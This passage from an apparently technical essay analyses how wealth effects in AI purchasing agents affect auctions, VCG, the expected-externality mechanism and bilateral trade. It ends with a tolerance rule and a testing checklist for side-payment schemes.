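The training set would have to consist mainly of riskless purchases, with the endowment and the price varying independently. Buchanan and Foster's method adapts easily to these purchases. The target log-odds of buying would be k(v − p), where v is the value of the good, p is its price and k controls how consistently the agent chooses. If a record is worth 43 credits and costs 27, and k is 0.1, the target is 1.6, so the agent should buy the record about 83% of the time, whether its balance is 1,150 or 93,150 credits.

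If every example had the same answer, the model could learn to ignore the balance or always buy. The examples below involve a record worth 43 credits to the user and would rule out several such shortcuts.

| Training example | Preferred choice | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The price is 27, with a small or large balance | Buy in both cases | Buying only when rich |
| The price is 60, with a small or large balance | Refuse in both cases | Accepting every offer |
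| The price is 27 and the balance is 20 | Don't buy | Ignoring the spending limit |
| The record is worth 86 to another user, and the price is 60 | Buy | Remembering one price for the good |
| The user already owns the record, and a buyer offers 60 | Sell | Demanding extra to give up a good |
| Unspent credits expire, and the price is 60 with a balance of 1,150 | Buy | Saving money that has no use |

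The set should also include goods whose value the prompt doesn't state. Otherwise, the model may learn only to compare two numbers. The developer could measure the model's WTP for each of these goods at one endowment and use that figure as the target at every other endowment. This would remove the wealth effect and leave the model's other preferences unchanged. If the model is acting for a user, the figure should come from the user instead.

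The developer should include gambles in the set only if they also care about risk. For risk neutrality, the correct choice is the one with the highest expected total of money and the good's value. For CARA with a constant WTP, the developer should calculate the labels from −exp(−a(v + m)) and include gambles in which the good is one of the prizes. In the earlier coin toss for the good and some money, an agent with v inside the exponent would split the prizes between heads and tails, while an agent with v outside it would be indifferent. Gambles like this can therefore teach the model a difference that doesn't appear in gambles over money alone.

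Thornley and MacAskill suggest varying the type of resource, the size of the prizes, the agent's starting wealth and the surrounding story, and they recommend paying out the winnings. They prefer real resources to points because a system trained to be risk averse about points might remain nearly risk neutral about everything else. A constant WTP in points could likewise fail to carry over to money. The developer should therefore train with several currencies and show the agent its balance in different ways, such as in the prompt or in the output of an accounting tool.

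The developer should keep some goods, currencies, formats and much larger endowments out of the training set and use them for the equivalence test described earlier. Testing only on familiar examples would be misleading. In the character-training research, models trained on the benchmark often answered in the old format and put the whole budget into the gamble when the list of options was removed from the questions.

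## What side-payment mechanisms require, and how close is close enough

Few agents will have an exactly constant WTP, even after training, so a principal needs to know how large the wealth effect can be before the planned payment scheme stops working. This limit varies widely between schemes. A second-price auction for one item works even if every bidder's WTP is a fixed share of its money, while other schemes need agents that are both quasilinear and risk neutral.

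### Auctions for one item

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* credits William Vickrey with showing in 1961 that this kind of pricing rule makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other bidders do. The reasoning is the same as for the BDM procedure, and it also holds for an agent with a wealth effect.

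The result is also efficient. Suppose the winner's WTP is p and it pays a lower price q, which is the runner-up's WTP. Reselling the item for q would leave the winner with its original money and no item, which it likes less than having bought the item at q. The runner-up won't pay more than q, so no resale would benefit both. When WTP rises with wealth, the winner is even less willing to sell. A multiplicative agent with 110 credits, whose money counts for 10% more when it has the item, bids 10. If it wins at a price of 6, it has 104 credits left and would ask 10.40 for the item. Baisa and Burkett describe the same effect in bidders who feel wealthier after paying less than their WTP.

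*Vickrey allocation rule with income effect* (Saitoh and Serizawa, 2008) extends the result to several identical items when each agent can receive at most one. ("Income effect" is another name for a wealth effect.) In this setting, Vickrey's rule is the only one that is efficient, makes honesty a dominant strategy, leaves nobody worse off for taking part and never pays a bidder. The working paper of the same title gives the example of companies bidding for operating licences. A high price can damage a company's ability to operate, which changes what the licence is worth to it.

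An outcome is efficient here only in the sense that the bidders have no further trades to make. Suppose two purchasing agents from the same firm bid for one item, and each offers 2% of its budget. The agent with $5,000 bids $100 and beats the agent with $1,000, which bids $20, even if the second agent's department needs the item more. In that case the auction has worked correctly, but the firm would have done better with agents whose WTP didn't depend on their budgets.

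### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism applies the same idea to a choice among plans. Each agent reports what every plan is worth to it, and the organiser picks the plan with the highest total. Each agent pays the amount by which its report reduces the total value for the others. In the workshop example, Ada values the evening plan at $4 and the morning plan at $10, and Ben values them at $7 and $3. The organiser picks the morning plan. Without Ada, Ben would have had the evening plan, which is worth $4 more to him, so Ada pays $4. Ben's report doesn't change the plan, so he pays nothing.

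To see why honesty is best, write t for the money an agent receives, which is negative if it pays. Let W(x) be the total value that the other agents report for the chosen plan x, and let C be the highest total they could have had without this agent. Then t = W(x) − C, and the agent ends up with

v(x) + t = v(x) + W(x) − C.

The agent's report can't affect C, so the agent wants the x that maximises v(x) + W(x). The organiser chooses x to maximise the agent's reported value plus W(x), so the agent gets the x it wants by reporting v honestly.

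Suppose the agent's utility is g(v + t), where g is any increasing function. Whatever the others report, honest reporting gives the agent the highest available v + t and therefore the highest g(v + t). The curvature of g doesn't matter because the agent never has to accept a worse result in one case for a better one in another. VCG therefore requires quasilinear preferences but not risk neutrality, and honest reporting is still optimal for the risk-averse exponential agent.

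VCG payments differ from side payments because the money has to leave the group. If Ben received Ada's $4, he could gain by claiming that evenings were worth $8 to him. The organiser would still pick mornings, by 13 to 12, but Ada's payment would rise to $5. To prevent this, someone outside the group has to keep the money, so Ben gets no compensation for losing his evenings. This matters less when one firm owns all the agents and can collect the payments itself.

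### Several units of the same good

Wealth effects are a problem when an agent can buy more than one unit, because the price it pays for the first changes what it will pay for the second. Suppose an agent has 100 credits, and its utility is its money multiplied by 1 if it has no records, by 1.25 if it has one and by 1.4 if it has two. It would pay up to 20 credits for the first record. If it got that record for free, it would pay up to 10.7 for a second, but if the first cost 10, it would pay only up to 9.6.

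In a Vickrey auction for two records with a single rival, the agent pays the rival's lower bid for its first record and the rival's higher bid for its second. If the rival bids 10 and 0, the agent should take both records, because its utility is 126 with two and 125 with one. If the rival bids 10 and 10, it should take only one, because its utility is 112 with two and 112.5 with one. In either case, the agent has to bid above 10 for the second record to win it. No bid is therefore right in both cases, so the agent has no dominant strategy.

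*Overbidding and Inefficiencies in Multi-unit Vickrey Auctions for Normal Goods* (Baisa, 2015) shows that bidders with positive wealth effects should bid their true WTP for the first unit and at least their ordinary demand for later ones. Ordinary demand is the highest price at which a bidder would want that many units if they all cost the same. For the second record, ordinary demand is 9.7 credits. The Vickrey auction charges less for early units than for the last one, which is like charging the last price for every unit and then giving a refund. The refund makes the bidder richer and more willing to buy. In one of Baisa's examples, a single bidder without quasilinear preferences is enough to make the Vickrey auction inefficient, while an auction that charges everyone the highest losing bid is efficient.

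*Efficient multiunit auctions for normal goods* (Baisa, 2020) proves that a different rule can keep all of Vickrey's desirable properties if a single number captures each bidder's private information and there are either only two bidders or only two units. With richer private information, no such rule exists unless the organiser is willing to subsidise the auction. A bidder's demand for a second unit depends on what it paid for the first, which depends on its rivals' reports, so it can't know its own demand without knowing theirs. An organiser will rarely know either a model's value for a good or the size of its wealth effect, so the negative result is probably the relevant one.

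Allowing even one type of agent that isn't quasilinear can make it impossible for a mechanism to keep all its usual guarantees. Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa (2025), in *Efficient and strategy-proof multi-unit object allocation problems with money*, consider rules that are efficient, make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off and never pay losers. Vickrey's rule has all four properties when agents are quasilinear and value each extra unit almost as much as the last. No rule has all four if agents can also be of one more type, with a wealth effect and a falling value for extra units. The wealth effect can even be negative. For example, a mobile carrier with little cash might pay more for a low-frequency licence because low frequencies require fewer base stations.

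There are exceptions here too. When each extra unit is worth at least as much as the one before, a single agent typically takes everything, and a suitable rule exists despite wealth effects. According to *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020), a generalised VCG also works when agents have positive wealth effects and regard each bundle of goods as either acceptable or useless. An agent that needs three particular records to answer its user's question, and has no use for any two of them, would regard bundles this way.

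### The expected-externality mechanism

In the 1970s, Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, devised the expected-externality mechanism, which keeps the money within the group. Each agent receives the total value that its report would bring the others, averaged over what they are likely to report rather than calculated from their actual reports, as under VCG. The others can't influence this payment, so funding it gives them no reason to lie, and the payments add up to zero.

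Apart from amounts that the agent can't affect, its average result is

E[v(x) + W(x)],

where E averages over the others' possible values. Honesty maximises this average if the others are honest and everyone agrees on the probabilities. It may not give the best result in each case, so an agent that dislikes risk can prefer to lie.

Suppose a switch to mornings is worth 100 credits to Ada. It will cost Ben either 40 or 120 credits, with equal probability, and only he knows which. A third agent, Cleo, doesn't care about the hours, so she collects Ada's payment and funds the payment to Ben. Ada pays the average loss that her report imposes on Ben. The last column of the table gives Ada's certainty equivalent if she has exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.01.

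| Ada's report | Her payment | Her result if Ben loses 40 | Her result if Ben loses 120 | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (honest) | 20 | Switch: +80 | No switch: −20 | 30 | 18 |
| 130 (overstated) | 80 | Switch: +20 | Switch: +20 | 20 | 20 |

A risk-neutral Ada reports honestly. An Ada with exponential utility overstates her value to get a sure 20 credits, and half the time the workshop switches even though Ben loses 20 more than she gains. Under VCG, she would have no reason to overstate. If Ben's loss were 40, she would pay 40 for the switch with either report, and if it were 120, overstating would make her pay 120 for a switch worth 100 to her.

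An agent can therefore have perfectly constant WTP and still be unsuitable for this mechanism. Training can change a model's attitude to risk, so the organiser has to test the finished agent for risk neutrality separately.

### Trade between one buyer and one seller

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer and a seller who bargain over a single good, each knowing only their own value for it, when either might value it more. It proves that if both are quasilinear and risk neutral, no mechanism can at once guarantee every worthwhile trade, give both sides a reason to report their values honestly, leave neither side worse off and avoid outside subsidies. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) presents the theorem as showing that private information is a fundamental transaction cost, which affects negotiations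 over patents, jobs and mergers.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Under VCG, when they trade, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's. If the seller values the good at 30 and the buyer at 70, the buyer pays 30, the seller receives 70, and someone has to supply the missing 40. Each trader gains 40, which is the whole gain from trade, so together they receive twice the gain that exists. The shortfall averages 16.7 per attempted trade, and the theorem rules out any design that would remove it.

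Quasilinear preferences are part of the reason for the impossibility. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade can become possible without them. In their example, a trader with money m has utility m without the good and (1 + θ)m with it, where θ is private. The multiplicative agent has this utility function, with θ = 0.1. Money is worth more to whichever trader has the good, so efficiency requires one trader to end up with both the good and all the money. A lottery can choose that trader, with each trader's chance of winning equal to its share of the money.

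If the seller has 100 credits and the buyer has 300, the seller wins everything with probability 25%. Its expected utility is 0.25 × (1 + θ) × 400, or 100(1 + θ), the same as before. The buyer's expected utility rises from 300 to 300(1 + θ). Neither has a reason to lie, because the lottery doesn't use their reports.

Few principals would want their agents to stake an entire budget on a lottery, even an efficient one. Garratt and Pycia's general theorem also relies on lotteries, though less extreme ones. It assumes that traders are risk averse, that WTP rises with wealth, and that utility does not depend too strongly on private information. A later version of the paper adds that sufficiently large risk aversion or wealth effects can also make efficient trade possible. Lu and Wang (2010), in *Efficient trading with nonlinear utility*, reach a similar conclusion for traders whose initial endowments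 are sufficiently unequal. These results cast doubt on the claim that quasilinear agents always bargain better, but they only weakly support building agents with wealth effects.

A fixed price is more practical. The organiser announces a price of 50, and the buyer and seller trade if both agree. Honesty is then best for any agent that prefers more money to less, whatever its wealth effect or attitude to risk. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the traders' combined gain averages 12.5, or 75% of the possible 16.7. A seller can also offer a menu of quantities and prices. *Strategy-proof Selling* (Goswami, 2024) gives a way to calculate the seller's best menu without assuming that the buyer is quasilinear.

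### When the best plan depends on who has the money

Wealth effects also make it unclear which plan a mechanism should select. Suppose a project costs 60 credits and only Ada, a logarithmic agent, values it. She would pay 9.5% of her money for it, and she and Ben have 1,100 credits between them.

| Ada's money | Ben's money | Ada's WTP | Efficient choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 95 | Build |
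| 100 | 1,000 | 9.5 | Don't build |

The project, its cost and both agents' tastes are the same in both rows. Both decisions are efficient, because in each case no other arrangement would make one agent better off without harming the other. The efficient decision changes when Ada has about 630 credits. If she starts with 1,000 and pays Ben 400 to settle some other dispute, she has 600 left and will pay only 57 for the project. A side payment meant to divide the gains from a separate agreement has therefore changed the efficient decision about the project. Utility is not transferable between these agents, so there is no fixed total for them to divide.

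Cornes and Bergstrom's condition, A(Y)X + B(Y), rules this out by requiring the shared plan Y to multiply the value of everyone's private money X by the same factor, A(Y). The project fails the condition because it multiplies the value of Ada's money by about 1.105 but leaves Ben's unchanged. If it multiplied the value of Ben's money by 1.105 too, each would pay 9.5% of what they had. Together they would pay 105 credits however they divided the 1,100, and building would always be efficient. So in a group of identical agents with a wealth effect, the efficient choice might not depend on how money is divided, even if it does in a mixed group.

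### A tolerance rule

For an agent with a small wealth effect, a rough rule is more useful than an exact theorem:

slope of WTP × largest payment < smallest value difference that decides the outcome.

The slope is how much WTP rises when the endowment rises by one credit. Suppose it is 0.02 and no payment exceeds 50 credits. A payment can then shift the agent's WTP by at most 1 credit. If the best plan leads the next by at least 5 credits, that shift can't change the choice. With a slope of 0.2, the shift could be 10 credits, which is enough to change the choice, so the agent would fail.

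When several agents have wealth effects, their shifts can add up. Six agents that each shift by 1 credit in the same direction could overturn a lead of 5 credits. The organiser should therefore compare the lead with the total shift, calculated using the highest plausible slope in the relevant range, such as the upper end of the confidence interval from an equivalence test.

The slope is not the same as the wealth elasticity, which measures percentage changes. To convert between them, use

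slope = elasticity × WTP / endowment.

An agent that is always willing to pay 4% of its money has an elasticity of 1, far outside the margin of 0.05 used earlier. With 1,000 credits, its WTP is 40 and its slope is 0.04, so a payment of 50 shifts its WTP by 2, and it passes the tolerance rule with a gap of 5. But if its principal gives it 1,000 credits for one negotiation and 5,000 for another, its WTP rises from 40 to 200. For agents whose budgets vary, the rule should use the largest difference in money between negotiations if that is greater than the largest payment.

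*Quantifying the Inefficiency of Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods* (Baisa and Essig Aberg, 2021) gives this kind of reasoning a firmer basis. It defines a bidder's wealth effects as at most k if an extra dollar raises the bidder's WTP for another unit by at most k dollars. In a Vickrey auction, the range of sensible bids for a second unit is then no wider than k times the bidder's ordinary demand price. In the two-record example, the slope for the second record is 0.107, and sensible bids run from 9.7 to 10.7.

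They also calculate the worst loss that such bids could cause. It is the gain that bidders could still make by trading in a competitive resale market after the auction. If the most any bidder would pay for one unit is 1, and M units are for sale, the worst loss is

Σ (M − j)k/(1 − jk), summed from j = 1 to M − 1,

as long as k is below 1/M. Otherwise, it is M − 1.

| Slope k | 2 units | 3 units | 10 units |
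|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 9 |

If the most anyone would pay for a unit is 50 credits, the worst-case loss from a slope of 0.02 is about 3 credits with three units and 49 with ten. The tolerance rule for a single choice is therefore too generous for a long series of purchases. Typical losses should be smaller, because the worst case requires a rival whose values are almost exactly those that produce the largest loss. Even so, the Vickrey auction does better on worst-case loss than an auction that charges every winner the highest losing bid, which can lose M − 1 even when all its bidders are quasilinear.

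The calculation assumes that WTP never falls with wealth and that bidders avoid bids that could never help them. GPT-4o tends to bid below its value in second-price auctions, which violates the second assumption, so the organiser has to allow for bidding errors separately. The published version of the paper, *Quantifying the inefficiency of multi-unit auctions for normal goods* (Aberg and Baisa, 2025), measures the loss by the compensation at stake in possible improvements and concludes that the Vickrey auction is nearly efficient when wealth effects are small.

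A principal can create a wealth effect by accident. Baisa and Essig Aberg show that a bidder who pays interest at rate r on spending above its budget has a slope of up to r/(1 + r). If a firm charges an otherwise quasilinear purchasing agent 25 cents for every dollar over budget, the agent's slope can be as high as 0.2.

### Willig's bound

A result by the economist Robert Willig from 1976 helps explain why economists often ignore wealth effects in small transactions. They usually estimate what a price cut is worth to a consumer from consumer surplus, which is the area under the demand curve and above the price. With wealth effects, this differs from the amount of money that would exactly match the benefit. Willig showed that when the difference is small, its size as a share of the surplus is about

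ηA/(2m),

where A is the change in surplus, m is income and η is the income elasticity of demand. If A is 50, m is 1,000 and η is 0.8, the error is about 2%, or 1 credit. If η varies, its lowest and highest values give lower and upper bounds.

A similar approximation works for a single purchase. An agent that already has the good will sell it for the WTP it would have if it were richer by the selling price. For a small wealth effect, the selling price is therefore higher than the buying price by a share of about

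elasticity × WTP / endowment.

An agent that always pays 1% of its money for an item has a gap of about 1% between its buying and selling prices. With 1,000 credits, it would buy at 10 and sell at 10.10.

Both approximations apply to one transaction at one level of wealth. With 100,000 credits, the same agent would buy at 1,000 and sell at about 1,010, so its WTP is a hundred times as high even though the gap is still 1%. Willig's bound can justify ignoring the wealth effect of a payment that is small compared with the agent's money, but not assuming that rich and poor agents will pay the same.

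### A checklist for side payments

The third check is informative only if the agent passes the first two. An agent that ignores money altogether, for example, will appear to have a constant WTP.

1. **The agent values the payment.** It should buy less often as the price rises and keep money that has a use. If it doesn't, give unspent money a fixed use and test again. If that fails, choose a procedure without payments, such as a vote or taking turns.
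2. **Its choices are consistent.** It should not buy more at a higher price with the same endowment, or contradict itself when the wording changes. If it does, try a simpler format, such as a rising price with yes/no answers. Otherwise, have the principal write down a value for each outcome and let an ordinary program place the bids.
3. **Its WTP is flat enough over the range of payments.** Apply the tolerance rule, and include differences in budget between negotiations. If the agent fails, limit the payments. With a slope of 0.2 and a gap of 5, they would have to stay below 25 credits. For a single item, a second-price auction avoids the problem.
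4. **It is risk neutral, if the mechanism requires it.** The expected-externality mechanism does, but VCG and fixed prices don't. If a quasilinear agent is too risk averse, use VCG and let someone outside the group keep the money.
5. **It can afford every payment the mechanism might require.** If it can't, the principal should raise the limit without charging for the extra spending. Where that is impossible, the choice of auction matters. Baisa summarises work by Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan on bidders with fixed budgets who value every unit equally. An efficient auction exists if the budgets are public but not if they are private.
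6. **The results hold in deployment.** Repeat the tests with the system prompt, tools and currency that the agent will actually use, and run a shorter version after every model update. If the results change, go back to the tested version or require the principal to approve each payment until the agent passes again.
7. **The principal's own wealth effects are known.** A family that would pay more for cleaner water after a large pay rise may want its agent to do the same. If the payments are small compared with the principal's wealth, Willig's bound suggests that a single stated value is accurate enough. If they are large, the principal should state values for several levels of wealth, and the organiser should use a fixed price or another mechanism that tolerates wealth effects.
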